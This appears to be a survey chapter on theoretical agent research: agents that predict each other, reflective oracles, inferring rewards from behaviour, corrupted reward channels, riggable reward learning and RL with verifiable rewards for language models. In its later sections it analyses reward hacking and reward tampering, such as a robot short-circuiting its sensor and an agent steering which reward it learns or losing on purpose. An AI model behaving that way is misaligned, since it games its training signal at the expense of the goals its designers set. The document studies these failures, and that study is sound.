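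This sensitivity makes it easy to raise an agent's score on the measure without teaching the agent anything about itself. Alexander and colleagues describe a wrapper that checks whether the agent would have taken the past actions in its history. If not, the agent repeats one fixed action forever. The wrapper changes nothing in ordinary environments, but it simplifies the agent's hypothetical behaviour, which makes many extended environments easier to learn. In one of them, the agent earns a reward for acting as if all its past rewards had been 0. A wrapped Q-learner would almost certainly have acted differently at some point in that imaginary history, so the simulated copy repeats its fixed action, and from then on the environment simply rewards that action.

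The software also needs a form of determinism. The environment trains its own copies of the agent to determine what the agent would do, and this works only if identically trained copies act identically. Agents may still use random numbers if all copies read them from the same list.

### Rational players who try to predict each other

The diagonal environment resembles matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ, so the second player wants to do what the first does not expect. They may play forever, each trying to learn the other's strategy.

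Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who choose optimally given their beliefs will learn to predict each other if each player's belief contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. It is hard to find a class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of such a class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. If the class is extended with tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, some beliefs have best responses outside it.

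Players' beliefs can easily exclude the truth, even in a game as simple as matching pennies. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, imagine players who each believe that the other tosses a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. In almost every round, one side looks slightly better, so a rational player shows that side for certain. Both beliefs are therefore wrong, because neither player is tossing a coin.

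*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) proves that in many repeated games, if players optimise and their beliefs are diverse enough in a sense Nachbar calls neutrality, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result by showing that, for a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy learnability, consistency and a diversity condition together.

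Foster and Young place no restrictions on beliefs and instead assume that each player's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range before play begins, and that each player knows only their own. Suppose the second player values a win with heads at 1.03 and a win with tails at 1. She is indifferent between heads and tails only if she thinks the first player will show heads with probability exactly 1.03/2.03, or about 0.507. After any number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so she could have made only finitely many predictions. The probability that her randomly drawn payoffs make her exactly indifferent at one of them is zero.

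She therefore shows one side for certain, and so does her opponent. If both predicted well, each would know what the other was about to do, and whichever was about to lose would switch. This version of the argument assumes players care only about the current round, but Foster and Young extend the result to players who look ahead. In these games, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. According to their preprint, the predictions are bad in almost every round, while the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* claims only that they are bad a positive fraction of the time.

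### Reflective oracles

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced a kind that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. A program can ask whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the probability equals p.

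That exception blocks the diagonal argument. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so either answer is false. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the exception allows the oracle to answer randomly in that case.

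Leike and colleagues use the same exception to build optimal agents. To choose between two actions with values V(A) and V(B), an agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2

and takes A if the oracle answers that this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes A. With equal values, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may choose at random, which costs the agent nothing because both actions are optimal. The resulting class contains every computable policy and also the optimal policies for suitable beliefs about the class, so it has a grain of truth.

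Leike points out that an agent with beliefs about this class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. Nachbar's theorems still hold, so such beliefs must fail at least one of his conditions in the games the theorems cover. In the oracle class, an agent may have to break ties at random to act optimally. Deterministic optimal policies exist, but agents typically can't compute them even with the oracle.

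Foster and Young's theorem concerns games whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range. Almost every number in such a range is uncomputable, so these games fall outside the computable games that Leike and colleagues consider. If payoffs can take only countably many values, Foster and Young's proof can no longer show that exact indifference has probability zero. Both theorems are true, and which one matters in practice depends partly on whether real players are ever exactly indifferent.

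A grain of truth is not enough for players to learn near-best responses if they don't know which game they are in. If their priors are dogmatic, one player may repeat heads, heads, tails for ever while the other always shows heads, although the second could win every round by showing the opposite side each time. Leike and colleagues prove that if the players use Thompson sampling instead, then for any tolerance ε, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

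Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known game. They prove the missing result and extend the construction to more than two actions.

The oracle is also a strong assumption. All players must share it, and it determines which of several consistent sets of predictions they hold. No program can compute its answers, although for a suitable oracle a program can produce guesses that eventually converge to them. Nobody can tell how long that will take.

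### Agents inside their environment

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself. It therefore can't represent itself as part of the world, or another AIXI as part of its environment, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. Having AIXI predict its own actions along with its percepts is not enough to fix this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies such a variant and proves that failures commonly attributed to AIXI occur in that framework.

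Reflective oracles allow a larger class of hypotheses. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents with beliefs about whole universes, including their own behaviour. Their class contains all computable universes and has the grain of truth property, so the agents' predictions of themselves and of each other can be consistent. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains how the oracle also distributes the probability that a program never produces an output, the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death.

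An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. An agent that takes the other's choice as fixed should defect, because defecting gains it 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. An agent that expects the other to make the same choice as it does with probability q values cooperating at 3q and defecting at q + 5(1 − q), so it should cooperate when q is above 5/7. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this reasoning, called evidential decision theory, is rational for embedded agents. Causal decision theorists reject it because neither agent's choice affects the other's.

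Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come to play nearly optimally given their own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agents never take. For example, an agent that always cooperates with its copy gets no evidence about what the copy would do if the agent defected.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. According to the researcher's note on S11 (Alexander's paper), the tool refused the paper and you need to confirm whether it can be used. I found no confirmation, so I did not draw on the S11 page. I based the passages on the parent-and-child environment and the diagonal argument on your brief and my worked examples. They therefore carry no S11 marker and should be checked against the paper if you clear it.

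## Can the intended reward be learned from behaviour or from a faulty signal?

For many tasks, nobody can write down the correct reward or build a device that always measures it. Designers then let the agent infer the reward from evidence, such as a person's choices or a signal that is sometimes wrong. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone never determines the reward.

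### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward R contains everything the person wants, and the planner p is the rule that turns any reward into a policy, so it includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy p(R). To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so it can predict every action and would learn nothing by watching for longer.

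Suppose Ann can order tea or coffee and always orders tea. The table gives four explanations and, for each one, what an assistant should bring her if it is true.

| Ann's planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What to bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Orders tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
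| Orders tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 1 | Coffee |

All four fit Ann's behaviour perfectly. The last row contains the general proof, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and follows that policy. Every reward is therefore compatible with every behaviour.

On the lamp machine, seeing the operator respond once to a green lamp was enough to choose between two rewards, but here observing more situations may not help. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R in every environment, because the two reversals cancel. For example, a rational Ann who likes tea always behaves the same way as a perfectly anti-rational Ann who hates it.

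### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Scientists also face many explanations for the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any program for a pair becomes a program for the policy once it also applies the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some useless pairs come close to this minimum, because a short program can build them from the policy:

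- a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes
- the previous pair with both parts reversed.

An assistant that believed the first would conclude that Ann wants nothing, and one that believed the second would conclude that she wants to do exactly what she does, including her mistakes. The reversed pair is also about as simple as the intended one, since a program that searches for the lowest reward need be no longer than one that searches for the highest.

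Simplicity favours the useless pairs only if the intended pair is noticeably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and support this with informal arguments. The intended pair determines how large a person's mistakes are in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of the planner would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of good. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may judge differently when the questions are in a different order. Choosing one pair therefore seems to require information that the policy doesn't contain.

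The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A person's policy is extremely complex too, so showing that the intended pair is complex does not show that it is more complex than the policy. If Ann's brain evaluates outcomes and then chooses imperfectly, the shortest program for her policy might do the same. The useless pairs would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer than the intended pair. A defender can answer that nobody has found a short rule for extracting the size of people's mistakes from their behaviour, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a shortest program can contain information that is hard to recover from its output.

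The argument about reversed pairs does not depend on the conjecture. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, a pair that is 20 bits shorter than its reverse is about a million times as probable. But the shorter pair may not be the intended one.

The same argument might seem to show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, a conclusion few physicists accept, because the history of the universe can also be split into laws and initial conditions in useless ways. For instance, one could count every event as an initial condition and leave the laws empty. But a physicist who could predict every event would have most of what she wants, whereas an observer who can predict every one of Ann's orders still doesn't know what to bring her. The contrast is only partial, since physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and the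 answer depends on how they separate laws from initial conditions.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply to several other objections.

- The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a specially designed language the intended pair could have the shortest program of all. They answer that a reasonable language must also express simple operations, such as a search for the largest number, in short programs. Designing the special language would in any case require knowing the intended pair.
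- Biases might be the best use of limited computing power in the environments where people evolved. They consider this very hard to apply in practice, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.
- People infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

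They call these *normative assumptions*, which concern which rewards are likely or what counts as a mistake. An observer might assume that when Ann calls one of her orders a mistake, it was one. If she says she is content with her tea, this assumption rules out the planner that always takes the lower reward. Her words alone can't rule it out, because speaking is also behaviour, and a thoroughly reversed planner would produce the same words. Perfect rationality is also a normative assumption, but it is plainly false of people. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that much weaker assumptions will be enough.

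A more basic objection is that people may have nothing in their heads that corresponds to a reward. If so, there is no true pair to discover, only more and less useful descriptions of a person. This undermines talk of Ann's "real" reward, but the assistant still has to decide which parts of her behaviour to serve and which to correct, and it cannot do so from her behaviour alone.

### What choices reveal when the planner is known

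If the observer knows the planner, far fewer rewards fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's classification of the differences between the rewards that still fit. Some differences, such as a change of scale, are harmless. The observer can eliminate the others by watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments.

How much behaviour in one environment reveals about the reward depends on the planner. If a person always goes to the warmest of three rooms, her behaviour doesn't show how she compares the other two. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes goes to the other rooms, and how often she chooses each one shows how much worse she considers it.

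Whether the intended reward can be learned also depends on how the reward is represented. Suppose a person can stay in a warm room or a cold one, or change rooms, and gets a reward of 1 for every step she begins in the warm room. The discount factor is 0.9, and the observer knows how noisy her choices are. A second reward function gives her 9 for entering the warm room, −9 for leaving it and 0 for staying in either room. It differs from the first by potential-based shaping, with a potential of 10 in the warm room and 0 in the cold one, so her choices would be the same under both rewards.

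- If rewards may depend only on the state, the second reward is not a candidate. Her choices then determine the reward up to a constant.
- If rewards may also depend on the action, the second reward fits, but a change in the environment can rule it out. Suppose the door jams while she is in the cold room. A reward of 9 for the action of changing rooms would make her push at the door for ever, while the first reward gives her no reason to push.
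- If rewards depend on the transition, she earns the 9 only by arriving, so the jammed door does not help the observer. No other environment would either, because shaping of this kind preserves behaviour everywhere. For the same reason, confusing the two rewards does no harm.

Transition rewards also allow the harmful ambiguity in the delivery robot's case, and an observer can resolve that ambiguity only by seeing what the robot chooses in the rain.

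### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice the observer assumes a planner that is only roughly right, and the effect depends on the kind of error. Suppose a person is Boltzmann-rational but the observer misjudges how noisy she is. Apart from shaping, the inferred rewards are then all too large or too small by the same factor, so the best policies stay the same.

A small error about the discount factor can do more damage. Suppose Ann faces the robot's earlier choice between 4 now and 5 in two steps. With a discount factor of 0.8, the later prize is worth only 3.2 to her when she chooses. An observer that knows the early prize's value could correctly work out the 3.2 from how often she chooses each prize. But if it assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it will infer that the later prize is worth 3.2/0.81, or about 3.95. If it were then asked to fetch one of the two prizes immediately,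 it would fetch the one worth 4 instead of the one worth 5.

Mistakes that follow a pattern mislead an observer who expects random ones. A beginner at chess might lose her queen to the same trap in ten games running. If the observer assumes that such a slip has a 10% chance of happening in each game, the chance of ten in a row is one in ten billion. The observer will therefore prefer the explanation that she wants to lose her queen, and will grow more confident in it each time she repeats the mistake.

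### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose things for what they lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health. If health is her reason, an assistant that assumes she prefers the taste will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

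They prove that a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible outcome. Their environment has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental goal comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

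The designer wants the highest long-run average reward, which the agent gets by always moving on. In the paper's numerical example, the learned reward is correct except that the instrumental goal has a reward of M/20 instead of −1. The table gives the averages for M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
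| Go to the instrumental goal and stay there | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the instrumental goal forever and receives −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy. It does not leave for the terminal goal's reward of 100, because about 100 steps of waiting follow each visit there. If ε were above 1/19, the waits would be short enough for the agent to leave despite the error.

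The general theorem uses a number β, between 0 and 1, for the degree of confusion. Apart from scaling and a constant, the learned reward is

(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward and V is the value of a state, meaning how much an optimal agent gains in total by starting there. In the example, the instrumental goal's reward is 1 lower than the common state's, but its value is about 97 higher, so even a small β makes it look attractive. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of confusion, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the learned reward has a true average of −1. For a minimum of 0.1, it is sufficient that ε is below 0.033 and M above 900.

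The environment in this theorem may depend on the degree of confusion. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of 0.02 does no harm, while a β of 0.021 produces the worst outcome. Each environment of this type with M above 1 has some level of confusion that does no harm, but no fixed level is safe in all of them.

Common methods of reward learning can produce this confusion. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that she adds up the rewards within each clip. Suppose she also considers how promising the final state is. If each clip shows a single step from the same starting state, the starting rewards cancel out and only the values of the final states affect her choice. The method then mistakes the entire value for the reward. In the three-state environment with ε = 0.01, this leads to the worst outcome for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns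 a mixture of reward and value.

The error comes from the assumed planner, not the data. An observer who knows the transition probabilities, and knows that Alice's choices reflect values, can calculate a state's reward from its value and the values of the states that follow. In the example, this gives −0.97, −1.97 and 99.03, which are the true rewards minus a constant. The calculation relies on Alice judging the values correctly. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method that uses the more realistic model of choice and fits reward and value separately.

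Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state environment. They expect similar failures wherever an agent can visit high-reward states only rarely but can often visit states with low rewards and high values. They cite a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and others with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Their other cases are hypothetical, such as an AI therapist that learns it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for one minute, and then repeats that exercise endlessly because a cured patient would stop coming. They concede that learned rewards will seldom fit their exact definition of confusion.

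### A corrupted reward signal

Receiving a reward at every step doesn't solve the problem if the signal can be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Unlike random noise, this error does not average out. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function determines the reward the agent observes, but they calculate regret only from the true rewards.

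"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent sees the same signal. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step.

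Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower and baking cakes. In one environment, each step in the shower is worth 1 and each step baking is worth 0. In the other, these values are swapped. Compared with the best policy for each environment, a robot that spends n steps in the shower loses 100 − n in the first and n in the second, so it loses at least 50 in one of them. The worst policy can lose 100. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same theorem to an assistant that knows a person's behaviour but not their planner, because the behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward.

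Everitt and colleagues next limit the corruption. The signal is true in safe states, such as those where the robot is back in the laboratory, and false in at most q of the remaining, risky states. They also make the environment easy by assuming that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states have high rewards. Even so, standard approaches can fail almost completely. With 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, an agent that maximises the observed reward can have a long-run regret of 0.99 per step. A Bayesian agent that treats the signal only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly. After exploring, it typically settles on one state that looks best. But in some environment with exactly the same signals, that state is almost worthless, and the best state is one that looks almost worthless.

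Choosing partly at random improves the guarantee. A quantilising agent picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays in it. The corrupt states may include the one that looks best, but they can't make up most of a large set. For 100 states with two corrupt ones, a threshold of about 0.86 keeps the long-run regret per step below 0.27. If only 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. These figures depend on many good states where the agent can remain, and the guarantee may be much weaker if the agent has to travel between them.

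Better information can solve the problem entirely. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and the agent sees a reward of 0 in state 1 and a reward of 1 in state 2. Either signal could be false, so the true rewards might be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If each state instead gives the agent a reward signal for both states, and both give 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, these must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

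Everitt and colleagues use the term "decoupled feedback" for settings where an agent can observe a state's reward from other states. They prove that an agent that can reach every state can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. With more than 2q observations, at most q are wrong, so the majority is right. Under the same condition, the Bayesian agent's regret per step tends to 0. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the condition holds only if nothing is corrupt or every state is safe. Feedback from a person in the laboratory who evaluates descriptions of other states could satisfy it.

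The remedy suits faulty sensors, because their readings depend on where the agent is, but not an evaluator who makes the same mistake everywhere, because every observation would then contain the same error. Correcting such an evaluator requires an assumption about how their judgements go wrong, just as inferring a reward from behaviour does.

### Learning processes that the agent can steer

An agent that learns its reward while it acts may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The child would get a reward of 10 for succeeding as a banker or 1 for succeeding as a doctor. If it already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it will ask its mother, because it expects more reward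 from pursuing the goal she gives it.

The child would ask its mother even if doing so cost 1 under either goal, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking its father. Yet asking the father is better by 1 for someone who wants to be a banker or for someone who wants to be a doctor, so the child accepts a sure loss under both goals to change which goal applies.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it learns on average over the possible outcomes. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward is a fact about the environment that the agent can discover but not affect. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact.

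Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides its goal.

Some manipulation therefore remains possible. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. An agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process does avoid the child's type of mistake,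 since it never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate reward. Any riggable process can lead to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

An experiment tested the career example on a small grid, where an agent could visit either parent, collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or collect a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The experiment compared an agent that adopts the first answer it hears with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. The table shows both agents' scores, judged by the mother's answer.

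| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows this | Visits the mother before taking the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

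In the second case, the ordinary agent treats both careers as equally likely until it asks. Taking the money then seems to be worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, and asking would only lower this.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent could be built to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that gives it no information about what the message would have been. The designers have to specify the imagined situation in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable, so the designers give up some control.

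## Can reinforcement learning teach a language model what it could not already do?

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is correct, so designers don't have to infer the reward. Developers use such checkers to train large language models, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Sceptics argue that the method only makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already give, and they base this partly on an impossibility theorem.

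### One question, one answer, one number

*ReSyn* (2026) describes a training loop in which the model receives a question and writes several answers. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

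In the formal model, the question is the state, the whole answer is one action, and the episode ends after one reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this setup to a bandit with sparse rewards, where each possible answer is an arm. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so an agent that had to try every arm could not learn in practice. Learning is feasible only because the model already gives sensible answers a reasonable probability before reinforcement learning starts. Researchers call the model at that point the base model, even if it has already learned from worked solutions.

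Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm, scores each answer by comparing its reward with the average for all the answers to the same question (*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If one of eight answers is correct, the average reward is 1/8, so the correct answer scores 7/8 and the others −1/8, before any rescaling. If all eight are wrong, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from that question.

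Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If π gives the base model's probabilities and π′ the trained model's, training then aims to maximise

expected reward − β KL(π′ ‖ π)

The KL divergence measures how far π′ has moved from π, and β sets the size of the penalty. For a single question, the best possible π′ is

π′(y) ∝ π(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y.

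### Answers with probability zero

In the first version of their paper, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, prove that a correct answer with probability zero under the base model keeps probability zero throughout training. The model never produces the answer, so no update can reinforce it, and the same is true after every later update. The proof makes three explicit assumptions:

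- Training starts from the base model.
- The answer's initial probability is exactly zero.
- Every update uses only answers sampled from the current model.

It also needs a fourth, unstated assumption, that reinforcing other answers can't raise the probability of this one. This assumption can fail in a language model because all answers depend on the same parameters. For example, a model could have one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and give answers A, B and C the probabilities 1/2 + θ, 1/2 − 2θ and θ. A and C are correct. The model never produces C at first, but reinforcing A raises θ, which makes C possible.

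The KL penalty also leads to the same conclusion. If the trained model gave any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the base model, the KL divergence would be infinite, so the penalised optimum never does this. This argument doesn't depend on how the model is parameterised, but it doesn't apply to training without a penalty.

Exact zero probabilities are rare in any case. Language models normally use a function called softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, so every finite answer has one too, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. According to a corollary of their theorem, the trained model's chance of solving a question at least once can't exceed the base model's in the limit of infinitely many attempts. But this is trivially true if every answer has a positive probability, because the base model's chance then tends to 1 for every question that has a correct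 answer.

### Answers with a very small probability

The penalised optimum can make a very unlikely answer common. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The table compares the probability of a correct answer under this optimum with the probability of seeing at least one correct answer in 10,000 samples from the base model.

| Base model's chance of a correct answer | Chance at the penalised optimum | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 samples |
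|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% | 0.01% |

In the third row, the optimal model would solve the question about once in 46 attempts, but a developer would need about three million samples from the starting model for a 95% chance of finding a success to reinforce. The reward expresses the task and the penalty allows a better model, but training is unlikely to find it. Random exploration failed on the combination lock for the same reason.

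Wu and colleagues also try to extend their theorem to small probabilities. Suppose the base model gives an answer a probability of at most τ, and the current model is within a KL divergence of δ from the base model. If the developer adds no separate source of exploration, one update towards the penalised optimum can raise the answer's probability to at most

e^(1/β) × (τ + √(2δ))

With β = 0.1 and τ = one in a million, this bound exceeds 1 once δ is above about one in a billion, so it rules out nothing in practice. For ordinary language models, the impossibility in the exact theorem therefore becomes a practical difficulty that depends on how many answers the developer can sample.

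### What happens with more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures what base models can already do by letting them try each question many times. Its metric, pass@k, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts.

A model that solves more questions than another on the first attempt can solve fewer when both get many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving any question on each independent attempt, while a trained model always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. On the first attempt, the trained model solves 60% of the questions and the base model about 1%. After 256 attempts, the base model has solved about 92%, and the trained model still only 60%.

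Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, before and after training with a 0/1 checker. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the questions than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per question. The same pattern appeared in programming and in questions about images.

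Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes, because the mathematics checker looks only at the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

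There is less evidence for the stronger claim that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. The base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this test used only two questions, with 16 solutions to each question from each model, so we can infer little from it about rarer solutions or other questions.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and others claim that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They started from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and used several techniques to keep its answers varied. They also reset the reference model for the penalty from time to time. Each reset allows the odds of a correct answer to rise again. With β = 0.1, a correct answer that starts at one in a million has a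 probability of 2.2% at the first optimum and 99.8% at the second, if training reaches them.

Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models and several others on mathematics, and most of them on other subjects, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The table shows how many questions each model and its base model solved at least once.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the base model | By neither |
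|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion, mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but some of the differences may be due to chance. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 8,192. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as Phi-4's would occur about one time in three, one as uneven as OLMo's about one time in seven, and one as uneven as ProRL's almost never.

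In a graph-colouring task with 20 points, ProRL's base model solved no questions on the first attempt, 29% within 256 attempts and 90% within 4,096. The first ProRL model solved 88% on the first attempt and all of them within eight. The base model could therefore already solve most of the questions, although a test with only a few attempts would make the ability look new. A planning task called Boxnet is better evidence for ProRL's claim, because the trained model still led the base model by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

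In other tasks, training made the model fail questions it had previously solved. The base model solved every question about family relationships within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved only 88%.

According to Wu and colleagues, defenders of this training reply that coverage shrinks only in specialised fields where the base model was already well trained. The counts only partly support this. In mathematics, the second ProRL model gained 9 questions and lost 62, or about seven lost for each one gained. Elsewhere it gained 39 and lost 113, or about three lost for each one gained. But as a share of the questions that at least one of the two models solved, its net loss was larger outside mathematics, at 6% against 4%.

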